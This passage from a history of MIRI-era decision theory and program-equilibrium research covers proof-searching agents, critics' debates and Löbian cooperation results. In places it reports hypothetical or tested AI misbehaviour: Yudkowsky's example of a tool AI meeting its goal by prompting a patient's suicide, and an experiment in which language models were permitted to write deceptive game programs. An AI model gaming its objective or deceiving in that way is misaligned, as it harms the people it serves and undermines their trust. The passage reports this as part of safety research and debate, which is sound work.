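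He was dissatisfied with this because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It was also unclear whether an agent with the rule would be reflectively consistent. The rule is also difficult to extend to an agent that reasons with probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action that has probability zero, but in the framework MIRI was then developing, this might only raise the action's probability to something infinitely small.

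Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, combined proof search with Dai's idea of choosing a whole policy. Their procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves would lead to each one, and returns the first policy it finds. This order protects an agent from misleading proofs when it uses the procedure to make its own choice, but not when it uses the procedure to judge other programs. Suppose a program can choose High, Med or Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code always outputs Low. PA proves that the program does not choose Med, so it also proves that if the program chooses Med, the result is worth 3. The procedure may therefore name Med as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein wondered whether a rock with "Low" written on it should count as an agent, and doubted that logical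 implication was the right way to define what would have happened if a program had chosen differently.

### Agent simulates predictor

Drescher posed a different problem to the list in April 2010, and Slepnev made it public in May 2011. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor completely. The predictor cannot run the agent's code, but it understands how such an agent reasons and how much computing power the agent has.

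The agent runs the simulation and learns whether box B is full. Either way, taking both boxes is now worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work this out without knowing the details of the agent's code and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation could still prove that the prediction will match its choice, take only box B, and get $1,000,000.

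*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* turns this into two formal examples. One player searches every proof in PA, while the other searches only proofs up to a certain length but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound.

| | Agent uses | Predictor uses | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Limited proofs in ZFC | All proofs in PA | Box B alone | $1,000,000 |
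| Second case | All proofs in PA | Limited proofs in ZFC | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first case, a short proof in ZFC shows that the agent takes only box B if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking only box B would lead the predictor to fill it. It cannot prove that anything pays more, so it takes only box B. Because the agent's search is finite, its result can be proved in PA, and the predictor fills the box.

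In the second case, the predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove how it ends and therefore whether box B is full. With the contents fixed, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays more. The predictor finds a short proof in ZFC that the agent will take both boxes whether or not box B is full, so it leaves the box empty.

A commenter argued that the agent in the second case might be right to take both boxes, because PA cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent has no guarantee that the prediction will be correct. Still, the agent proves that taking only box B would yield nothing, which is troubling when agents that do take only box B get the million. The chicken rule doesn't help, because it only keeps the agent from proving what it will do itself, and the problem here is that the agent has proved too much about what the predictor does.

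In 2011, Slepnev published a similar result for a simple bargaining game. A human and a proof-searching agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9, and writes 1 because it can do no better. The human gets $9 even though they can't predict the agent in any detail.

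Nesov's 2012 post tentatively approached Drescher's problem by extending the chicken rule to the predictor. The predictor would try to prove that the agent takes only box B, and would leave the box empty if it failed. The agent would begin with a brief search and take both boxes if it could already prove that box B was full. In that case the predictor would have filled the box because of a false proof, which sound axioms rule out, so the agent's brief search can never find a proof that the box is full. The agent could still prove that the box will be full *if* it takes only box B, and it would act on that proof before it had time to simulate anything. Nesov left open the problem of showing that both players would behave this way. Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world were opponents that it should avoid predicting. Nesov suggested that it might avoid predicting any event,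 if it could still prove what would happen given each of its own actions.

### UDT2

Dai had sent the list his own proposal, UDT2, in 2011. An agent using UDT1.1 ignores its observations but not its calculations, which in Drescher's problem include the prediction. UDT2 is meant to make the agent ignore most of its calculations as well. The agent spends a short time choosing a program to handle all further observations and calculations, then runs it and takes whatever action the program outputs.

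In Drescher's problem, the agent might compare two programs. One simulates the predictor and then takes whichever boxes pay more, while the other takes only box B. The agent has not yet simulated the predictor, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on which program it chooses. It expects the predictor to leave box B empty for the first program and fill it for the second, so it chooses the second and gets $1,000,000. The agent keeps all its computing power, and in problems where more calculation does no harm, it can choose a program that calculates for as long as is useful.

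The proposal depends on how long the agent thinks before it chooses. If it thinks too long, it will have simulated the predictor and will want both boxes. If it stops too soon, it may not understand the problem well enough to see that the predictor responds to its choice. Dai had no rule for choosing a stopping point in between, and the right point may differ from one problem to the next. Two UDT2 agents can also each try to settle on a program before the other does, which leads to the hasty commitments that Dai was still worried about in 2023.

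UDT2 also needs a theory of logical uncertainty, because the agent chooses its program before it has proved what the program will lead to. A search for proofs cannot provide such a theory, and nobody on the list had one. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Slepnev described the idea publicly in September 2013, after a MIRI workshop on the subject. In 2016 Dai called a similar proposal the "obvious" next step for updateless decision theory and noted that several other people had suggested it.

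## Early doubts and the move to public workshops

Unlike Slepnev's proof-searching agents, timeless decision theory (TDT) had no complete definition that doubters could check for mistakes, and by the end of 2009 some readers had lost patience.

### "Vaporware"

That December, Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) invited LessWrong readers to join the Singularity Institute's projects, including research on decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". Yudkowsky said TDT was unusual among his ideas because he could discuss it openly, so it was one of the few pieces of his technical work that outsiders could judge.

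In the comments, one reader told Yudkowsky that he had not "shipped" anything and called TDT "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never released. Yudkowsky answered that Dai and some others had understood the theory from what he had posted, and that any philosophically competent person who had read the books he cited could reconstruct it. He doubted that publishing more would satisfy his critics. He expected them to ask next for a journal article, then for prominent supporters, and then for the agreement of the whole field.

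Dai, Yudkowsky's main example of a reader who had understood TDT, was not satisfied either. He knew enough about the theory to get research ideas from it, but not enough to look for flaws, which he thought a scientific publication should allow readers to do. If the theory was wrong, a reader trying to reconstruct it would get stuck without knowing whether the mistake was their own or Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky replied that his posts would take a reader as far as he had got. His central formula still contained a part he had not worked out, and he refused to hide such gaps behind Greek letters. He thought causal decision theorists had done so and had then failed to notice how much work remained.

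Two months later, Drescher found a serious flaw in TDT, but only after Yudkowsky had told him what it meant for one computation to depend on another. This supports Dai's complaint.

One reader of the 2010 manuscript gave up after about 25 of its 111 pages and skipped to the section on the timeless decision procedure, where he found one long sentence describing the procedure and a promise to present it formally later. The manuscript ended with a notice that it had been cut off. Another reader defended the use of prose but agreed that the work lacked technical rigour. In April 2013, MIRI announced a shorter paper on TDT by Alex Altair, a former research fellow (MIRI 2013).

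In 2012 the institute also granted $20,000 to the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain the theory to other academics. Two of her papers on decision theory had won places in an annual selection of the best work in philosophy. *Funding Good Research*, a LessWrong discussion of the grant, includes the explanation that the work cost this much because Briggs would have to decide which points to emphasise, then fit about 200 pages of material into the 20 or 30 that a journal would accept. One reader thought this was a lot to pay if the institute only wanted a journal article, but good value if it wanted philosophers to notice.

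Briggs gave up on the paper. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, later said it had been too much work even for Briggs. He thought writing in the style philosophers expected would drive Yudkowsky mad. Muehlhauser thought he could perhaps do it himself, but would need a lot of time. The episode shows that the theory was hard to condense. Philosophers did not judge it until Yudkowsky and Soares submitted the paper on functional decision theory that Schwarz refereed.

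### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI, had a more basic objection. In 2008 the institute had helped fund his open-source project, OpenCog, and he had taken the title of Director of Research. He was still an adviser in 2010, when commenters on his blog told him that building an AI without a proof of its safety was like killing everyone. He responded with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), which argued against the belief behind their alarm, that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

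He could not find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he assembled one from remarks he had often heard from people around the institute:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might quickly lose its respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for humans to stop it.
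4. Unless that AI started from a provably safe design, it would probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the others. He expected AI to approach the dangerous level gradually, which would leave time for experiments. Researchers could build early systems such as "artificial toddlers" and robot maids, study their behavior, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results.

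He also doubted that anyone could prove a useful AI safe. A proof about an ideal computer applies to a real one only if the current laws of physics are right, and nobody could define friendliness precisely enough to prove anything about it. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. One of his designs, GOLEM, might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

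In LessWrong's discussion of the essay, a reader objected that Goertzel had misunderstood the second premise. The main worry, the reader said, was that programmers would never get roughly human values into an AI because they underestimated how complex those values were. The institute engaged with Goertzel directly in January 2012, when *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began a published conversation with a list of what the two agreed on.

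Yudkowsky responded later that year, rejecting the idea, which he associated with Goertzel, that the institute was using mathematics to escape from uncertainty. Proving that an AI's self-modification was stable would not make the AI safe, he wrote, because most goals that could be proved stable would still lead the AI to kill everyone. A proof would only give the AI a chance of turning out well. He and Goertzel agreed that a proof could not guarantee safety, but Goertzel thought that working without one was the normal way to do science, while Yudkowsky thought it was certain to end in disaster.

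### Karnofsky's critique

Donors often asked GiveWell about the institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote on its blog in June 2010 that AI carried enormous risks but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010). The following year he debated the question with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Tallinn suggested developing "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly (GiveWell, 2011). He admitted that their value was hard to judge so far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was his objection. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

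On 11 May, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. He complained that it published little for its size and spent most of its time on other things. In early 2011, for example, it had told GiveWell that Michael Vassar, then its president, was planning an expert panel on subjects such as nutrition. He also cited its lack of impressive endorsements, its reluctance to test itself against measurable goals, its unproven belief that its people were unusually rational, and a theft of nearly $119,000 in 2009. His three main objections, however, were to the case for the theoretical work.

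He thought that an AI designed to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would have a more than 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. To illustrate the danger, he quoted Dai's comment that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still find errors in security proofs or in the definitions of security that the proofs use.

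Karnofsky preferred what he called a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. He described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action would best achieve some aim | Explain the result to the user |
| Agent | Calculate which action would best achieve some aim | Carry out the action |

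If programmers can separate the steps, they can build the tool and leave the decision to people. A very intelligent tool might also help researchers work out how to build a safe agent, which would make their earlier theories unnecessary. This was one reason he expected the institute's work to be irrelevant. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

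Yudkowsky replied that the tool's second step was much harder than it sounded. A chess computer can recommend a move, but its reason is a search through billions of positions that no one could follow. If the designers tell the program to choose explanations that people understand and that prove accurate, it may find bad ways to succeed. He adapted an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die whatever happens. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Somebody would have to specify mathematically what counted as a good answer, and Yudkowsky thought this would take the same skills as designing a safe agent.

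He conceded that if everyone knew in advance that the AI would not modify itself, the institute would put less emphasis on how a program can reason about itself and would not spend extra time specialising in it. But he thought it unlikely that anyone could build a smarter-than-human tool this way.

Karnofsky continued the argument in the comments, using the example of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. He suggested that people could use a practical version of AIXI as a tool by having it report its predictions. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own future sensory inputs, using a huge collection of programs that nobody can interpret, so people could not simply ask it what would happen in the world. Karnofsky answered that software developers had often made complicated programs understandable, and asked for examples in which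 they had needed to prove a program safe before running it.

Muehlhauser responded to most of the other objections in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He argued that companies would have strong incentives to turn tools into agents, so even if six teams stopped at a tool, a seventh might not. Later experience partly supports both sides. Language models began as programs that only produced text, much as Karnofsky expected, and their developers then turned them into agents.

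In response to the charge of irrelevance, Muehlhauser said that the institute wanted a team of experts who could judge, among other things, which research was likely to remain useful. It did not mean to develop one theory regardless of how AI turned out. The need for such judgment is a reason to employ experts, but it does not show that any particular theory they had produced would be useful. One reader found the answer "unsettling" because it seemed to avoid saying anything specific. Muehlhauser promised that Yudkowsky would soon publish a series on open problems in Friendly AI, and said that committing to a single approach so early would be worse. The reader pointed out that the institute had existed for over a decade.

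### The workshops

The institute announced a "pivot to research" in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). It had sold its conference, the Singularity Summit, and put most of the proceeds into a fund for a Friendly AI team. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over its interest in teaching people to reason better.

The first workshop had taken place in Berkeley the month before. Yudkowsky spent a week there with Paul Christiano, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The institute mainly wanted to learn how large a research team should be and whether the problem was tractable. It had thought there was only a small chance of a significant result. The four estimated that they had produced enough for one to three papers.

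MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists five more workshops in 2013. Several dealt with the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a program has in trusting a successor that reasons the same way it does.

| Workshop | Participants | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley | 4 | Probabilistic reasoning about truth, as a way round the Löbian obstacle |
| April 2013, Berkeley | 12 | Probabilistic reasoning about truth, cooperation between programs, the Löbian obstacle |
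| July 2013, Berkeley | 8 | The Löbian obstacle, probabilities for mathematical statements |
| September 2013, Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
| November 2013, Oxford | 11 | Reflective agents, probabilistic logic |
| December 2013, Berkeley | 13 | The Löbian obstacle, probabilistic logic |

Thirty-five people attended at least one workshop. Yudkowsky was the only one to attend all six and the only one listed as MIRI staff. The meetings were invitation-only, but MIRI published their dates, topics and participants, often in advance. In March, MIRI (2013) named the eight people who would join the original four for the first part of the April workshop. They included Fallenstein, the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford student who later became a critic of MIRI's approach. The original four then continued alone for almost two weeks.

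Dai, Drescher and Slepnev from the decision theory mailing list attended the September workshop with Yudkowsky, Christiano and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. They collected well-posed problems, made some progress on formalising updateless decision theory, and invented new puzzles, including the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. The December group included the mathematical physicist John Baez and Nate Soares, who was then at Google. Soares, Fallenstein, LaVictoire and at least three other guests from these workshops later worked at MIRI, so the meetings also helped it find staff.

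MIRI now posted unfinished papers. In June 2013 Yudkowsky put a draft of about 20,000 words, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, on LessWrong and asked readers to report mathematical errors. He had done the research with Herreshoff and refined it at the first two workshops. The draft was the second item in the series on open problems that Muehlhauser had promised. One impressed commenter wrote that a year earlier the institute had seemed to be "stalling" while it paid for Harry Potter fan fiction and popular science books.

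### Whether the critics caused the change

There is some evidence that the criticism influenced the institute. Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. He said he was working on both, and within about a year the institute was publishing the kind of technical work its critics had said was missing.

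But he also said, in a comment on Karnofsky's post, that the institute was already making comprehensive changes. In his longer reply, he explained that it had concentrated on building a movement because a research team would need a few million dollars a year and enough interested people to recruit from. The December newsletter similarly attributed the change of course to the institute now having enough supporters to find researchers it could hire, and did not mention Goertzel or Karnofsky. Muehlhauser was writing to donors and had an interest in presenting the change as planned, but Herreshoff had occasionally worked with the institute on the mathematics of Friendly AI since 2007, so the research itself was not a response to either critic.

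The critics probably had more influence on how the institute published than on what it studied. Goertzel had asked for experiments on early AI systems and Karnofsky for more attention to tools, but the workshops still focused on proofs, self-reference and decision theory. In October 2013 MIRI's leaders discussed its strategy with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and later the head of Anthropic. MIRI published a summary of their disagreements and a 62-page edited transcript (MIRI, 2014).

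## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Yudkowsky had argued that two separately written programs could cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they reason alike, but timeless decision theory gave neither program a way to check that the other reasoned as it did. The April 2013 workshop led to a paper that provided such a check for programs that can see each other's code.

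Two people each write a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input, can analyse it in any way, and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The programs play once, for the same payoffs as before: $2 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and $3 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets nothing.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) traces the study of this game to J. V. Howard, who wrote about it in 1988, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. In 2004 Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Mutual defection is the only stable outcome in this sense when players choose moves directly, but when they choose programs, a player who switches programs can also change what the opponent does.

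The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn $2 each, while an author who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most $1. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because the code an author submits causes the other program's move.

However, CliqueBot defects against a program that does exactly the same thing but has one extra space in its code or is written in another programming language. Two programmers who both want to cooperate must therefore agree on the exact text beforehand.

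People on LessWrong worked out cooperation between identical programs independently of earlier academic work. In the discussion of *AI cooperation is already studied in academia*, Slepnev said that he and LaVictoire had each searched for earlier work and found nothing. Slepnev had used the wrong keywords, and later found the earlier papers by accident.

### From forum posts to a paper

Yudkowsky had suggested a more flexible rule: cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Slepnev turned this rule into a pair of proof-searching programs in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). He wrote that the two programs could be very different, such as a human-made AI and one built by an alien crystal. He warned that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete, and later thanked the readers who checked it.

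MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the result, starts with Slepnev's halting-oracle model of December 2011. Two months later Nisan Stiennon, a mathematics student at Stanford, applied the model to cooperation between programs. LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral researcher in Madison, tried to formalise timeless decision theory as a program later named Masquerade. In August 2012 Slepnev showed him that the program failed because of Löb's theorem. LaVictoire fixed it the next month by letting the program move from one formal system to another.

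LaVictoire taught Masquerade to the other participants at the April 2013 workshop. They modified it to produce a family of programs, the most successful of which, PrudentBot, Christiano devised near the end. LaVictoire posted a draft on LessWrong in June, and in December Fallenstein found a gap in the proofs and fixed it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky, appeared in January 2014.

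### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Löb's theorem shows that PA proves two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if PA proves that the other does. Suppose two programmers have written FairBot independently, in different languages. Let A stand for "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B for "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □ means "PA proves".

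1. The code of FairBot 1 shows that it cooperates if it has a proof of B, so PA proves □B → A. In the same way, PA proves □A → B.
2. Any proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. PA can verify this, so PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. From steps 1 and 2, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot therefore has the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

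The argument uses only what the programs do when a proof exists, so their source code can differ in any way, provided that PA can prove step 1 from it.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It earns $2 from this opponent when it could have earned $3.

Some people regard cooperating with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, as a virtue. Bárász and colleagues answered with a facetious example about a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. Many things that do not respond to predictions of our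 behaviour could likewise count as CooperateBots. If a player cares about the opponent's welfare, the payoffs should already include that, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

PrudentBot cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

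PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove but PA+1 has as an axiom.

FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass the second test. PA can check the PA+1 proof, so within PA only the first test remains, and that test is the same as FairBot's. The argument from Löb's theorem then works as before, and PrudentBot cooperates with both. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

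The table gives the winnings of the program named at the left of each row:

| | against DefectBot | against CooperateBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | $1 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| CooperateBot | $0 | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| FairBot | $1 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| PrudentBot | $1 | $3 | $2 | $2 |

Against each of these four opponents, PrudentBot earns at least as much as any of the others would.

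It does so by examining how its opponent treats a third program, and Bárász and colleagues showed that a check of this kind is necessary. Suppose a program considers only what PA can prove about the opponent's move against it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with it. The program then has the same information about FairBot as about CooperateBot, so it must treat them the same way.

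### How a computer can settle a contest

No algorithm can predict the outcome for every pair of programs, because that would require solving the halting problem. Bárász and colleagues avoided this problem by studying *modal agents*. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about the opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because its move depends on the opponent's text.

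Contests between modal agents can be analyzed with provability logic, which studies the phrase "PA proves that" without regard to what the statements are about. The agents' moves are defined circularly, because each depends on what is provable about the other's move. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such definitions have exactly one solution if every reference to a move is inside the phrase "PA proves that", as it is here.

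A computer can find the solution in rounds. It counts every claim of the form "PA proves X" as true in round 0, and in each later round only if X was true in all the earlier rounds. After a finite number of rounds the moves stop changing, and these are the moves the programs actually make.

Two FairBots cooperate in round 0, and therefore in every later round. FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot in round 0, but DefectBot defects in that round, so FairBot defects from round 1 onwards. PrudentBot takes one round longer to defect against CooperateBot, because its second test assumes that PA is consistent. In round 0 even "PA proves 0 = 1" counts as true, so PA counts as inconsistent and anything that assumes its consistency holds trivially. CooperateBot therefore does not fail the test until round 2.

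At the workshop, Bárász and Herreshoff wrote a program that works out such contests automatically.

### Programs with limited time

FairBot searches proofs of every length, so on a real computer it would never defect against DefectBot, because it would search forever for a proof that DefectBot cooperates. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for programs that stop searching at a fixed proof length. Critch, Dennis and Russell state a simplified version of this result in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022).

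Let p(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and let f(*k*) be a computable length limit that increases with *k* and eventually exceeds some multiple of log *k*. Suppose a proof system can prove that, for every *k* above some threshold, p(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters. Then the system proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some possibly higher threshold.

Their version of FairBot is DUPOC(*k*), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches proofs of up to *k* characters. Let p(*k*) be "DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with a copy of itself", and let f(*k*) be *k*. If p(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes p(*k*) true. The theorem then applies, so two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough.

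Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, who discussed it in small groups for around five minutes. About 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the search would find no proof and the programs would defect. By the same theorem, two copies of the mirror-image program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), defect when *k* is large, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier.

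*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved, for one proof system, the open problem of what happens when DUPOC plays against CUPOD. The system has symbols for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols therefore turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so their proof searches either both succeed or both fail, and they make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. The proof assistant Lean has checked the result, as part of about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents.

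PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. Bárász and colleagues mentioned finite versions of their programs, but Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing logic could provide one for every modal agent. To tell that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot needs a proof that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. Duclaux and colleagues explain that when the search covers proofs of up to *k* characters, nobody knows whether a proof of its failure can also fit within *k* characters. The unlimited PrudentBot avoids the corresponding difficulty by using a stronger system, PA+1, but a program with a length limit can only raise the limit.

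It is also unknown how large *k* must be for two copies of the limited FairBot to cooperate, and Levine lists this as an open problem. Running time is another obstacle, because if a program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, its search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC could run on an ordinary computer with a better search method, but left building it as an open problem.

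A program can also avoid proofs by simulating its opponent and copying the resulting move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating immediately instead of running a simulation. If that probability is 1 per cent, a chain of simulations ends after about 100 runs on average. However, DefectBot can then exploit the program 1 per cent of the time.

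### No best program

PrudentBot does well against the four programs in the table, but it is not the best choice against every opponent. Someone can always write a program that cooperates with every program except PrudentBot. Bárász and colleagues proved that even among modal agents, whenever two agents behave differently, a third cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot.

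A modal agent can also defect too early against an opponent that is slow to cooperate. WaitFairBot defects, as DefectBot does, in many early rounds of the calculation described above, then begins to act like FairBot. If the delay is long enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will have started defecting before WaitFairBot would cooperate. The paper states this result without a proof because the proof had grown too long to include.

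Bárász and colleagues doubted that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice. They thought PrudentBot might be good enough against programs that arise naturally, but they had no formal way to specify which programs those were.

Choosing among several good outcomes is a separate problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, different cooperative programs can often cooperate with each other. DUPOC cooperates with a program that needs only to prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's before it cooperates, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a generalised PrudentBot whose versions all cooperate with each other. But if two players must divide a sum of money, they may favour different splits, and the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot have no rule for choosing one. When three players divide a prize by majority vote, they face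 the problem of shifting coalitions that Hanson had raised.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither player gains by being the only one to abandon DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which the others can be built, in a library of eight programs that included DUPOC, CUPOD and the two constant programs. These equilibria fall into three groups: one where both players always cooperate, one where both always defect, and one where both cooperate 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DUPOC at least one time in nine.

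They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population they sampled ended up cooperating fully. This result assumes one answer to the unsolved question about proving that a search fails, which affects two of the pairings. Under the other answer, 95.9 per cent of populations still end up cooperating fully. These figures depend on which programs are in the library, but they suggest that cooperation can spread without the programmers agreeing on it beforehand.

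LaVictoire compared the contests to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which had illustrated the value of being tough but fair. He took the new results as a hint that good communication could produce cooperation without the usual costs of enforcement. The paper is more cautious, stating that the theorems do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate, since real agents rarely have perfectly reliable access to each other's code. It presents the results as evidence only that such cooperation is possible.

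### Language models as players

Language models can now write programs for these games and read their opponents' programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand such code. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84 per cent of the time with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string.

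They then had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and the researchers ran each pairing ten times. At every stage, both players saw the code their opponent had used in the previous stage, then wrote a new program to play ten rounds. The researchers told some players only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others that they were allowed to deceive.

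The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and mostly settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. When the researchers used the scores to model which types of player would spread, all-honest and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, players told only to maximise their score displaced both other types.

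Results from ten-round games are weak evidence about the kind of cooperation FairBot achieves. Over ten rounds, a program can reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves, so it can cooperate safely without reading any code, but FairBot has to decide before it has seen its opponent do anything. The programs in these games also did not have to prove anything about each other.

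## The tiling agents paper and the Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it also stops an agent that acts only on proofs from approving a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which they released as a draft in June and revised on 7 October.

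Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated self-modification as a special case of building another agent, in which a program builds a successor on its own hardware and then hands control to it. Since most rewrites should leave most of a program unchanged, they studied agents that approve successors with the same goal and nearly the same design. If each successor can approve the next one in the same way, the design repeats like tiles on a floor, so they called these *tiling agents*.

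In the tiling agents paper, Yudkowsky wanted to begin with a problem so precise that people could check whether a proposed solution worked, rather than describe a realistic AI. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, he explained that the paper used first-order logic, a standard formal language of mathematics, because logicians already had tools for making it describe its own proofs. He thought it was a poor way to represent most of the world outside a computer chip. He compared the paper to a description of a machine that plays perfect chess with infinite computing power. Such a description would not have enabled anyone to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but he argued that a person who cannot give it is confused about chess and has no hope of building a practical chess program. He admitted that he could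 not be certain the comparison held.

### The case for proof

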